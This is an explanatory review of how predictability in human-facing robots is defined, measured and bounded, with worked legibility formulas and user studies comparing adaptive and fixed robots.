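# Predictability in robots that work among people: definitions, measures, bounds and the cost to adaptive behaviour

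## What predictability means for a robot among people

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences. Many robots now share floors, tables and roads with people who did not program them and may never have seen one before. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of Roomba vacuum cleaners that have run in private homes at more than 50 million, and several companies are building humanoids for homes. Engineers, regulators and customers tend to agree that such robots should be predictable, but they often mean different things by it. The disagreement matters most for robots that respond to people, because some of a person's unpredictability carries over into the robot's behaviour.

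### One corridor, several kinds of prediction

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying a cup of tea down a hospital corridor to the last room on the left. A nurse who has worked alongside it for months walks behind it. A visitor who has never been in the building before is walking towards it, and the nurse has told her where the tea is going. Then a child runs out of a doorway a few metres ahead of the robot. The robot brakes hard and spills some of the tea.

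*Observer predictability* is how closely a robot's motion matches what a person expects, given that the person knows its goal. The definition follows *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014). The visitor found the hard stop unpredictable because she expected the robot to steer round the child. The nurse expected the stop because she had watched the robot stop for trolleys and beds. A figure for observer predictability therefore means little unless we know whose expectations it refers to.

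*Repeatability* is how little the robot's behaviour varies when the same situation recurs. It does not depend on what anyone expects the robot to do. An engineer could measure it by running the same scene thirty times with a dummy child on a rail and recording where the robot stops each time.

A *behavioural bound* is a stated limit on what the robot may do, such as a region, a speed, a force or a probability of collision. "Never faster than one metre per second, and never moving within half a metre of a person" is a bound. The robot in the corridor may have stayed within this bound even though it startled the visitor and spilled the tea, because the bound covers only speed and distance.

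All of these terms describe the robot, whereas the *human motion forecast* is the robot's prediction of where a person, here the child, will be over the next moments. A person's prediction of the robot and the robot's prediction of a person are easy to confuse, and a planner may need both. The controller in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) forecasts a pedestrian's movement from recent positions and separately models what the pedestrian believes about the robot. A better forecast need not make the robot easier to anticipate, and could make it harder if the robot slows for a child whom its sensors have detected but the visitor has not yet seen.

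### What the person is supposed to know

The phrase "given that the person knows its goal" leaves open what counts as the robot's goal. In a corridor, the visitor can easily guess the robot's destination because there are only two ends, but she wants to know which side it will pass her on. Goyal and colleagues compared these two kinds of goal with 45 people who repeatedly walked a hallway while a real robot came towards them. People moved more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, particularly when the robot kept updating the side it signalled.

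That signalling is called *legibility*, meaning how quickly and confidently a person can infer the robot's goal from its motion so far. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that legible and predictable motion are different and often conflict. A corridor can be an exception if "goal" means destination. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the direct path to one end makes no sense as a path to the other, so the expected motion is also the clearest.

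Predictability also depends on how much of the robot's behaviour the person has already seen. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) calls a plan *t*-predictable if someone who knows the overall goal and has seen the first *t* actions can work out the rest. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires a person to foresee every action from the start, and it is probably closer to what people do in corridors. In the paper's in-person study, participants did better with a robot that planned this way than with one that followed the optimal plan, and they preferred working with it.

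### Why a fixed rule produces varied behaviour

A *policy* is the rule or trained network that turns what the robot senses into actions. In symbols, *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is the state, *a* is the action and π is the policy. A deterministic policy always gives the same *a* for the same *s*, but the robot may still behave differently each time it goes down the corridor, because *s* may differ.

A robot that follows a fixed rule can still seem unpredictable to someone who can't see everything in the state *s*, such as a child crossing ahead. Suppose the robot drives at one metre per second, halves its speed if anyone is within three metres, and stops if anyone is within one and a half. If a child darts across 3.2 metres ahead and vanishes, the robot keeps its speed. If the child does the same at 2.8 metres, the robot slows down. A nurse walking behind can't see the child past the robot, so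 she can't tell why it slows down on some occasions and not others, even though the rule contains no randomness.

People also react to the robot, and their reactions change what it does next. The child sees the robot slow, decides there is time to cut in front, and so changes *s* again, which makes the robot stop. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, account for this by defining a joint state that combines the states of the robot and the people around it. A complete description of such a robot's behaviour must therefore include how people behave near it.

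Small differences in a robot's behaviour can grow even without people around. Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, treat behaviour as emerging from the robot, its task and its environment together. They filmed a small mobile robot from above and estimated its Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which two nearly identical starting points drift apart. The gap grows as *e* to the power λ*t*. The exponent was about 0.1 per second when the robot followed a wall and about 0.3 when it roamed like a billiard ball. At those rates, a small error grows tenfold in roughly 23 seconds of wall following but in under 8 seconds of roaming. Adding an obstacle to the arena left the exponent at about 0.3, so in these tests the task affected it far more than the surroundings did. The obstacles were stationary, so these tests provide little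 evidence about surroundings that move.

This makes repeatability awkward to measure. The settled procedure for a factory arm is to send it back to one commanded position many times and measure how closely the positions it reaches agree. Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014) gives typical values between 0.010 and 0.100 millimetres. Outside the factory, a situation can be repeated only approximately. *CLIFT* (2026), a project on fine-tuning humanoid policies, notes that trials on real hardware cannot start from identical states. Small changes in lighting, object placement or wear can make a task much harder.

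The approximation can be poor. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) had a low-cost desktop arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He did twelve pairs of runs, each pair testing one trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of balls. The outcome changed between the first and second run for 40 of the 120 arrangements, compared with about 44 expected if outcomes were independent at each pair's average success rate. An arrangement's first result was therefore only a weak guide to its second. This is one arm and one task, and the exact figure won't carry over to other robots. But *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that put three policies through three rounds of 18 real-world tasks, found a similar pattern, with stable overall scores but varying results on several individual tasks. A stable average may be enough for a hospital buying a robot, but a visitor who meets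 the robot in a corridor is exposed to the outcome of a single trial.

### What more watching would fix

The visitor and the nurse saw the same robot. They differ mostly in *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having observed too little. If the robot always stops for children, the visitor will learn this after ten more encounters. Until then, it can still surprise her, even if its behaviour is perfectly repeatable. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) formalises the point that behaviour can be perfectly predictable under one model of the robot and still not be predictable to a person who is unsure which model applies. The visitor could predict the robot's behaviour if she knew whether it was the kind that stops or the kind that swerves.

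*Aleatory uncertainty* is inherent variation that further observation cannot remove. The standard example is a die, and *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) also uses it. Someone can understand exactly how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll. In the corridor, the child who might dodge left or right on a whim is a source of this uncertainty. The robot may be another, since some learned policies generate each movement from random noise.

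Whether a robot's behaviour seems random or rule-based depends on who is observing it. Its occasional slowing may seem random to the nurse walking behind it, while an engineer with the sensor log can see that it follows a three-metre rule. Feeling able to predict a system also differs from being able to predict it. In a study using a text classifier, Schuff and colleagues found that added randomness made people's predictions worse but did not make them feel less able to predict.

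### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

A behavioural bound has to hold up against people whose movements are uncertain, and there are two main ways to state it.

A *worst-case bound* holds for every human movement allowed by stated physical assumptions. The usual tool is the *reachable set*, all the positions a person or robot could occupy by a given time. If the assumption is that children in a corridor never exceed three metres per second (an invented figure), then half a second from now a child will be within 1.5 metres of her current position, excluding anywhere the walls block. A robot that always stops before that region reaches it will never drive into her, though she may still run into the robot. If she is riding a scooter at five metres per second, the assumption is false and the bound no longer holds.

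A robot that planned for every worst case would have to creep past every doorway on a ward that it couldn't see into, in case a child was just inside. Road vehicles have the same problem. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) opens with an example in which two automated vehicles cannot proceed at a zebra crossing because conventional methods compute such a large reachable set for a pedestrian.

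A *probabilistic bound* holds with a stated probability, given assumptions about the data or the model. For example, the robot keeps at least half a metre from the child in at least 99 out of 100 encounters, provided that children here move like the children in the recordings. This bound allows the robot to travel down the corridor at a useful speed, but it doesn't limit how badly the remaining encounters can go.

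The meaning of such a probability depends on the period it covers. Gonzales and colleagues derive a guarantee that the robot and the people around it stay in a safe state with probability at least 1 − γ over one control interval, the short time between two decisions. If γ were 0.01, for example, and an encounter lasted fifty intervals, the guarantee for the whole encounter would be only 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61 per cent. The robot's actual safety record could be far better, but the bound does not establish that.

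Some methods fall in between. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) discards the human actions that a model considers too improbable and treats the rest as equally possible. This shrinks the region to avoid, but the robot then relies on the model being right about what a person won't do. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) describes a case where the model is wrong, because a person steps around an obstacle that the robot has no information about and the robot's model of where people walk does not account for the detour.

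### Predictable is not the same as safe

Pagliarani and colleagues put predictability and safety on separate axes because predictable behaviour can coexist with harmful contact, and a robot built to limit contact forces may still be difficult to read. A heavy cart that rolls down a corridor at constant speed and stops for nobody has excellent observer predictability and near-perfect repeatability, but it will injure a child in its path. A light, padded robot that moves slowly, hesitates and changes sides is hard to anticipate, but at worst it annoys people.

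The separation isn't complete, because a person surprised by a robot can step backwards into a trolley. Fast, close approaches can cause an involuntary startle, according to the same framework, and unclear signals can lead people to put their hands in the wrong place. Motion that is harmless in itself can therefore contribute to an injury by surprising someone, and a bound on the robot's force or speed doesn't account for this.

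### Three kinds of adaptation

*Adaptation* is a change in the robot's behaviour in response to people or surroundings. It can happen in the moment, through learning during use, or through a software update. Each kind makes a different property harder to maintain.

Adaptation in the moment mainly threatens observer predictability. In Gonzales and colleagues' method, the safety margin widens when the forecast of a person is uncertain and narrows when it is not. This is sensible and keeps the probabilistic bound intact, but a pedestrian can get a wide berth one day and a narrow one the next without being able to see why, because the difference depends only on the robot's internal forecast.

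Learning during use threatens repeatability, because the same scene can produce one behaviour in March and another in May. It also surprises the people who know the robot best. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a learned policy that improves while the user still expects the behaviour shown in the first demonstration. In the corridor, that user is the nurse, because the visitor has no expectations from earlier use.

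A software update threatens a robot's behavioural bound most, because the evidence for that bound came from the old software. A speed limiter in the motor hardware still works after an update, but a statistical bound may no longer hold, even if the code that calculates it is unchanged. The bound is based on recordings of people reacting to the robot's old behaviour, and people may react differently to the new behaviour.

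There is little direct evidence on updates. Cowling's closest test was to retrain policies with the same demonstrations and training recipe, changing only the random seed. Four versions of SmolVLA trained on 50 demonstrations scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. With 200 demonstrations, the versions differed mainly in how often the arm started moving. Two other policies showed no clear difference between seeds, but ten trials per version could have detected only a large one. Retraining can therefore change a robot's behaviour considerably without anyone intending it, and a short test may miss the change.

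### Five questions for any claim of predictability

"Our robot is predictable" is too vague to check. Five questions turn it into something that can fail:

1. Who has to predict what? The visitor anticipating the robot, the robot forecasting the child and an inspector verifying a speed limit have different jobs.
2. What does somebody actually measure? It might be the match with people's expectations, the spread of stopping points over thirty runs, or the number of times the robot broke a limit.
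3. What does the claim assume about people? It may assume that they run no faster than three metres per second, that they resemble the people in the recordings, or that they are looking where they are going.
4. What happens when that assumption fails? The child is on a scooter, and the robot either has a *fallback*, a behaviour such as stopping that it switches to when normal operation can no longer be trusted, or it carries on as if nothing had changed.
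5. How much adaptive behaviour does the robot give up? If it keeps to one line and halts whenever anyone is in sight, the visitor will learn its habits within a minute, and on a busy ward the tea may never reach the last room on the left.

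## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

A claim of predictability is easiest to test when only the robot moves. Dragan and colleagues analysed such a case in 2013, in which a person watches an arm reach for one of two bottles side by side on a table. The arm does not react to the watcher, so it needs no forecast of human motion, and all that matters is what the watcher can infer from the arm's motion. Their definitions are still in use. For example, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates them with a reach towards one of two adjacent targets.

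### Guessing the motion and guessing the goal

Observer predictability depends on inferring the arm's motion from its goal. Someone who knows that the arm is going for the left-hand bottle can picture the reach before it starts. Legibility depends on the reverse, inferring the goal from the motion.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference between legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People try to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but in a diary they write in their usual scrawl. A friend who opened the diary would expect that scrawl.

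If the bottles stand at opposite ends of the table, a direct reach is both predictable and legible. If they stand close together, the first half of a direct reach looks much the same for either bottle. The arm can reveal its goal sooner by bending outwards, away from the wrong bottle, but few people would expect that path.

### The formulas

To score a motion, a planner needs a model of what the watcher expects. Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect the arm to be efficient. They express this as a cost *C*, which is low for efficient paths and high for wasteful ones. The predictability score of a path ξ is

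exp(−*C*[ξ])

This equals 1 for a path that costs nothing and shrinks towards 0 as the cost grows.

Legibility needs a model of how the watcher guesses the goal, and here the planner uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal *G*, given the motion so far, is proportional to

P(*G*) × exp(−*C*[ξ so far] − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

P(*G*) is the probability of goal *G* before the arm moves, *S* is the starting point and *Q* is where the hand is now. *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to *G*. The formula adds the cost so far to the lowest cost of finishing, then subtracts the lowest cost of the whole trip. The result is the waste in the movement if *G* is the goal. If the waste is near zero for one bottle and large for the other, the watcher should judge the first more likely to be the goal.

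The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole motion:

∫ P(*G*\* | ξ up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the beginning, because any reach becomes clear by the time the hand closes on a bottle.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the scores differ. The hand starts at (0, 0), with bottle A at (1, 0.2) and bottle B at (1, −0.2). It reaches A in two straight steps, and the cost function is the sum of the squared step lengths. At first, both bottles are equally likely to be the goal. The legibility score gives the moment after the first step twice as much weight as the end, when the goal is certain.

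| First step goes to | Cost | Predictability | Probability of A after first step | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1), straight towards A | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| (0.5, 0.4), bending away from B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 2), a very wide swing | 7.74 | 0.0004 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

After the straight step, the hand has wasted nothing if it is going to A and only 0.08 if it is going to B, so the watcher can barely tell which object it is reaching for. The bend wastes 0.18 on the way to A but would waste 0.50 on the way to B.

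The model scores the wide swing in the last row as the most legible of the three. It would score an even wider swing higher, though a real person would probably conclude that the arm had malfunctioned. The formula can't account for this because it divides all the probability between the two bottles. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how far the planner may stray from the expected path. In their tests with novice users, legibility rose within this limit, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

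The result also depends on which goals the planner assumes the watcher is considering. If the example includes a third bottle at (1, 0.6), the bend through (0.5, 0.4) gives that bottle a probability of 0.40 and A only 0.34, so a motion meant to indicate A suggests the wrong bottle. A cluttered kitchen table has many such bottles. The corridor robot described by Goyal and colleagues relies on the same kind of inference, using only a set of candidate intents and the cost of the motion so far. They note that the model could also include richer context, such as a map or past behaviour.

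The scores also depend on the scale of the cost. If every cost in the example were ten times higher, the probability of A after the first step would be 0.69 for the straight path and 0.96 for the bend. A higher scale describes a watcher who expects the arm to be almost perfectly efficient and so treats even a small detour as strong evidence of the goal. The scores can therefore rank paths for one assumed watcher, but a predictability of 0.59 from one laboratory and 0.50 from another can't be compared unless both used the same cost.

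### Videos of a dot, a robot and a person

Dragan and colleagues tested whether real watchers behave like the modelled one by showing videos to 432 people online. In each video, a simulated point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for a target along either the predictable or the legible path. The researchers measured predictability by asking people how well the motion matched what they had expected, and legibility by timing how soon people could guess the goal.

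Overall, people rated the predictable path as closer to what they expected, which is consistent with the theory. The effect of path type on these ratings was F(1, 310) = 21.88. (F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. If the type of path made no difference, a value this large would occur in far fewer than one in a thousand experiments.)

In the separate results, the prediction held for the point robot. For the human, the paper reports it as supported but gives *p* = 0.28, which is far from significant. That may be a misprint, but the figure as printed does not support the prediction. For HERB, the predicted difference did not appear. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each expected a different motion.

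HERB's failure matters most, because HERB was the only actual robot in the comparison. Unlike a dot, an arm with several joints can carry its hand along the same line with the elbow high or low, and people may expect one or the other. The formulas can account for this, since *C* can include anything the watcher expects of the body, the arm or the gaze. But someone has to find out what each watcher expects, which Dragan and Srinivasa name as a key challenge. If watchers expect different motions, no single path can match them all.

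One way around this is to familiarize people with the robot's motion. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa let people watch a robot move and then tested how well they could predict its motion. Their predictions improved significantly with practice, but the size of the improvement depended on how natural the motion was. A nurse who sees the same arm every day will get better at predicting its motion, though perhaps not good enough if it moves unnaturally.

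Where a watcher stands also affects what they can see. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier planners assumed people could see the robot's full configuration at every moment. From the side of the table, an outward bend may look straight.

### Making tea with the robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 18 people did a task that depended on guessing the robot's goal correctly, whereas a wrong guess while watching a video has no consequences. For each tea order, the robot fetched a coloured cup from a set of four, and the participant gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Participants could start sooner if they could tell early which cup the robot was reaching for. The main test was the third order, when the two remaining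 cups were further from the robot and closer together.

Each participant worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. Its paths came from a planner that searches partly at random, so they could twist and double back. The researchers generated a few of these paths and chose the least legible, which put functional motion at a greater disadvantage than an average path would have. All three motions lasted equally long.

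On the test order, people took 33 per cent less time to identify the cup with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

The gain in time to finish the whole order was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), although 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion. In videos of the sessions, some people identified the cup early and started on the ingredients, but then looked back at the robot to check. This may explain the smaller gain, since an early hint saves less time if people don't fully trust it.

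Surprisingly, people tended to rate the legible motion as more *predictable* than the predictable one, and their ratings of the two qualities were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.91). Some described the direct path as inefficient, or said that it had headed for the other cup at first, which it had not. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, and felt they had expected whichever motion made the job easier. In an online follow-up, 16 people first thought about the motion they expected and then chose between videos, with no job to do. They chose the predictable motion about 70 per cent of the time.

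People explained functional motion differently, saying that the robot seemed to be searching or that it had "tricked" them. The motion came from a random search and was not intended to hide anything. One participant, however, noticed that the cups came in the same order every round. He could therefore predict the next cup despite the arm's erratic, unreadable motion, and he worked beside it almost without delay.

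The tea study was designed so that participants responded to the robot but it never responded to them. This prevented the robot's reactions from confounding the comparison, but it also means the study cannot show what happens to predictability when an arm changes its reach because a hand is in the way.

### Plans that give away their own ending

A person who already knows the overall job may still need to know the order in which the robot will do it. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* deals with this case. For a plan with actions *a*₁ to *a*_T, a starting point *S* and a known goal *G*, *t*-predictability is

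P(*a*_{t+1}, …, *a*_T | *S*, *G*, *a*₁, …, *a*_t)

At *t* = 0, before the person has seen anything, this is observer predictability for the whole plan. The cost again enters through exp(−β*C*), where β sets how close to optimal the person expects the robot to be.

In the reaching task, the planner has a fixed goal to convey. When a robot has to visit five targets, the planner can choose where to start and finish, as long as the robot visits them all. Suppose the shortest route starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three is unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, the route is longer, but anyone can guess that it will visit 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order.

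In an online experiment, 200 people saw none, one or two of a robot's stops and guessed the order of the rest. One planner took the shortest route, and two others chose routes that would be easy to guess after one stop or after two. The model's predicted chance of a correct guess correlated with people's success across layouts (*r* = 0.87). When people had seen no stops, they guessed best with the shortest route. When they had seen one, they guessed best with the planner designed for one stop. After two stops, people guessed better with either of the other planners than with the shortest route, but those two planners did not differ significantly from each other.

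The version designed for two stops frustrated people. Its first moves could look senseless because the design allowed wasted moves early on if they made the finish clear. Even people who saw both stops, and tended to guess well, complained of "weird starting points". One person who saw fewer stops wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

The researchers left this version out of the in-person study, in which 14 people steered a small robot with a phone and had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before a larger robot did. The planner designed for one stop did best, and 12 of the 14 people preferred it.

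The method depends on a correct assumption about how much people have seen. A visitor who looks up halfway through has missed the informative opening. The researchers expect a weighted mixture of different values of *t* to work best in practice, but they did not test one. Clarity also reduces efficiency. In the continuous-motion version of the method, a robot choosing between two passages would take the narrower one because it leaves less doubt about where the robot will go next.

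### What warehouse workers ask for

People who share a floor with robots all day might want something simpler than a carefully curved path. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper summarized what Amazon's warehouse workers wanted from mobile robots that move carts. They drew on a focus group with 24 workers, a shift that one researcher spent moving carts, and three small studies around real robots.

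In a study that tested lights as turn signals, participants talked most about lights because the researchers kept asking about them. After lights, they commented most on motion, twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature. They wanted straight paths, a steady distance from the walls, few jerks and no sudden reverses.

The workers asked for signals, though, to show where a robot was going. They repeatedly suggested blinkers, and one participant suggested a sign on the back giving the destination. Nobody proposed that a robot should turn early to show its direction. Even when workers acted out the robot's part, they flashed imaginary blinkers or waved. They did suggest that robots keep to one side of an aisle, so that people can tell from far off which side to pass on. The effect is close to that of legible motion, but the robot follows a standing rule.

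The workers never tried blinkers and legible motion against each other, so this doesn't show that blinkers work better. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes many candidate signals, including exaggerated paths, gaze, displays and lights. Fraune and Knepper still consider legible motion worth testing in warehouses, and they warn that people may dislike what they asked for once they experience it.

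Some workers wanted less adaptation and said a robot should behave the same whether or not the person near it is in a hurry. Most expected simple robots and were content to walk around them if they were dependable. But when the researchers told them to imagine smarter robots, they wanted robots to give people the right of way and to clear narrow passages before a person arrived. The focus group wanted priority to go to whoever had the heaviest load or the worst view. A robot that does this will behave differently from one encounter to the next, and a worker can anticipate it only by knowing its rules and seeing what it has detected. Fraune and Knepper leave open how a robot could give way without seeming inconsistent.

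Like the tea makers, the workers inferred too much from how robots moved. When a robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one participant took it as a sign of good brakes and thought it could probably stop for a person. The participant had no information about whether the robot's sensors could detect a person.

### Replacing the assumed cost with recorded expectations

HERB's five watchers with their five expectations suggest that planners should collect expectations instead of assuming them. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes a shift towards observer models trained on data, and Pagliarani and colleagues proposed a general way of measuring predictability along these lines in October 2026. Their measure is

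*M*_pred = (1/*N*) log *p*_H(ξ | *g*\*, *s*)

Here ξ is the robot's completed path, *N* is the number of steps it is divided into, *g*\* is the robot's actual goal and *s* is the context. *p*_H is a probability distribution over the motions that people expect, so a higher score means that the path matches their expectations more closely. The older score is a special case in that, if *p*_H is proportional to exp(−*C*), both measures rank paths with the same goal, context and number of steps in the same order.

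The difference is where *p*_H comes from. Pagliarani and colleagues would ask people to demonstrate the motion they would choose or endorse for the task, then fit a distribution to the demonstrations. This distribution can represent disagreement between people. If half the demonstrators bring a cup round from the left and half from the right, it has two peaks, and a path up the middle scores badly even though it is the average of the demonstrations.

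Demonstrations can be hard to collect, and a person's arm may not move like the robot's. Corrections provide further evidence, as people watch the robot work and step in when they object. A second model estimates the probability that a given motion goes ahead without intervention. Multiplying the two probabilities for each motion and rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the refined distribution.

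Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of demonstrators pass a cup straight towards the patient, 30 per cent bring it from the side and 10 per cent from above. When the robot copies them, people let it finish the straight approach only half the time, but the other two nine times in ten. Weighting each share by how often people let the robot finish, then rescaling to 100 per cent, gives refined shares of about 45, 41 and 14 per cent, so the straight approach is now only slightly ahead of the approach from the side.

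Both sources of evidence rest on assumptions about people. The motion someone would choose may differ from the motion they expect from a machine. Someone may also interrupt because the robot is too slow, or not interrupt a startling motion because it ended too quickly. Pagliarani and colleagues call the estimates proxies and say that tests under new conditions are needed to examine how the estimates depend on the people sampled, the context and the way feedback was collected.

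Averaging log-likelihood over a motion can also hide a sudden lunge. If 99 of a motion's 100 steps have a log-likelihood of −1 and the lunge has −20, the mean is −1.19. A motion that is very slightly odd throughout can have the same mean, but a patient would not regard the two as equal. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and they want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour alongside the score.

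They advise designers to make a robot's motion, including its fallback, more predictable as uncertainty grows. Their example is a humanoid with soft arms handing a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. When the robot is unsure how the patient will move, its training should favour the motion that people expect. It can favour speed when uncertainty is low and nobody is too close. The safety limits apply in both cases.

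This would slow the robot where a surprise is most likely to do harm. But the robot would then move carefully at some times and quickly at others, and the patient cannot see the uncertainty that determines which. Pagliarani and colleagues ask for smooth transitions, which should at least prevent a sudden change halfway through a handover.

All of this is still a proposal, and Pagliarani and colleagues have not fitted *p*_H to real patients or shown that a higher score means fewer surprises. They suggest checking the score against questionnaires, how accurately people anticipate the robot, and how often they intervene. The tea study is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, because its participants tended to give the higher predictability rating to the motion that people in the follow-up were less likely to expect.

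## Adaptive and fixed robots compared by the people who use them

The tea study left open whether a robot that responds to people is harder to predict. In four other studies, people tried both an adaptive and a fixed version of a robot. They clearly preferred the adaptive version in two and leaned towards the fixed one in the other two. None of the four measured predictability directly, so most of the evidence comes from participants' remarks about it.

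### Adaptation that made a robot harder to follow

Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, put a small ball-shaped robot on a tabletop with a hill, a pit and one open edge. They asked 16 people to work out how it explored and to keep it from rolling off. Each person spent about ten minutes with each of two versions of the robot. Both versions started with the same neural networks, which the researchers had trained in the same arena. In one version the networks then stayed fixed, so the robot still reacted to walls and hands but always by the same rule. In the other, the networks kept updating, fast enough to get the robot out of the pit within 20 seconds.

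The learning rule favours sensor readings that vary but that the robot can still predict from earlier ones. This did not make the robot easier for the people at the table to predict. Once someone had nudged the learning robot, it was hard to tell what it would do next, whereas the frozen one mostly drove in circles and almost always turned left when it hit a wall.

Fourteen of the 16 participants described the two versions differently, though their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any of eight scales for qualities such as warmth and competence. The researchers concluded from the written answers that fast learning had made the robot "too unpredictable", and some participants preferred the frozen version's stable pattern. But the frozen robot also went near the open edge less often, so it was less work to look after. Only two participants mentioned that it mostly circled,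 so the others may have found it steady without working out its rule.

A robot stretching coach drew similar comments from a much smaller group. In *StretchBot*, Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues (2026) compared a scripted routine with one that a large language model adjusted. Given information about the person and the objects in the room, the model chose whether to start the next exercise, point to something useful such as a water bottle, or end the session. Three people tried both versions for eight to ten minutes each.

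On five-point scales, the adaptive coach averaged 3.67 for adaptability and the scripted coach 1.67, but the scripted coach scored higher for trust, at 3.33 to 2.67. With three participants, the trust gap is two rating points in total, so one person could have closed it by answering differently. Two of the three preferred the scripted coach, partly because it felt smoother and more predictable. However, the adaptive coach sometimes took 3 to 10 seconds to respond, and it interrupted the routine with extra prompts. A faster coach that adapted just as much might have done better.

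### Adaptation that people preferred

In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 16 people built small Lego models beside an industrial arm and handed them to it. The adaptive version slowed in steps as a person came closer, down to 30 per cent of full speed, and changed its path to avoid anyone within 40 centimetres. The fixed version kept to one path at full speed.

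Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the adaptive arm. Reported workload was also lower with it, averaging 8.36 against 9.65 on a standard questionnaire (*p* = 0.013). The study's closest measure of predictability was an item rated from "confusing" to "clear", on which scores above 0.8 count as positive. The adaptive arm averaged 2.1 and the fixed arm 1.2.

Only two participants mentioned predictability unprompted, and they disagreed. One liked the fixed arm for its constant speed and path, while the other found the adaptive arm more predictable. They may have been trying to predict different things. A constant speed and path make it easier to know where an arm will be in two seconds, but someone mainly concerned about being hit can be more confident with an arm that slows down and goes around them. A third participant feared a collision because the fixed arm "ignored me and moved fast".

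The design also removed some of the uncertainty that adaptation might have caused. Both versions collected the finished model every 35 seconds, and the schedule had enough slack that slowing down never delayed the handover. The researchers explained the adaptive behaviour beforehand and let everyone try it, because people in a pilot study hadn't noticed it at first. Even then, five participants said they hadn't consciously noticed any adaptation while building.

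The adaptive arm averaged 67 per cent of the fixed arm's speed, and the study did not test a slower fixed arm. People may therefore have preferred the adaptive arm partly because it was slower, or because it was quieter, since three mentioned the noise. The slowdown could also cut output by up to a third. Three of the 15 who preferred the adaptive arm said they would probably choose the fixed one if they had a demanding production target.

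Adaptation can also speed up the work, as Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, found with 196 people and virtual robots. Participants clicked on tasks scattered across a screen, and their cartoon figure travelled to each one. Some tasks needed only one partner and others needed both. Everyone worked with three robots:

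- The fixed robot planned once at the start and changed its plan only if it became unworkable.
- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task.
- The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot was told which task they had clicked. For the rest, it inferred the task from the figure's movement using Bayes' rule. The inferences were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, but people still finished a layout 0.47 seconds faster on average with the inferring robot than with the reactive one, and 0.52 seconds faster with the reactive robot than with the fixed one. On seven-point scales covering trust, fluency and similar qualities, the inferring robot scored 0.91 points above the reactive robot, which scored 0.72 above the fixed one. The preference for the predictive robot grew over the 45 rounds.

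Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the adapted actions probably matched what people expected, because people tend to assume that a partner will plan sensibly around a shared job. The robot and the person did the same one-person task 18.1 per cent of the time with the fixed robot and 8.6 per cent with the inferring one. That is consistent with the idea, but a robot that was good at avoiding the person's task would produce the same result even if nobody could predict it. The timer also stopped while people chose their next task, so the results exclude any time they lost wondering what the robot would do next.

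### When adapting raises predictability

A robot that never adapts can be unpredictable too, because people's expectations change with the situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery cart finds a doorway clear in seven encounters out of ten. When the doorway is clear, 90 per cent of onlookers expect the cart to go through, and when someone is standing in it, 90 per cent expect the cart to wait. A cart that always goes through will do what an onlooker expects 66 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a cart that waits only when the doorway is occupied.

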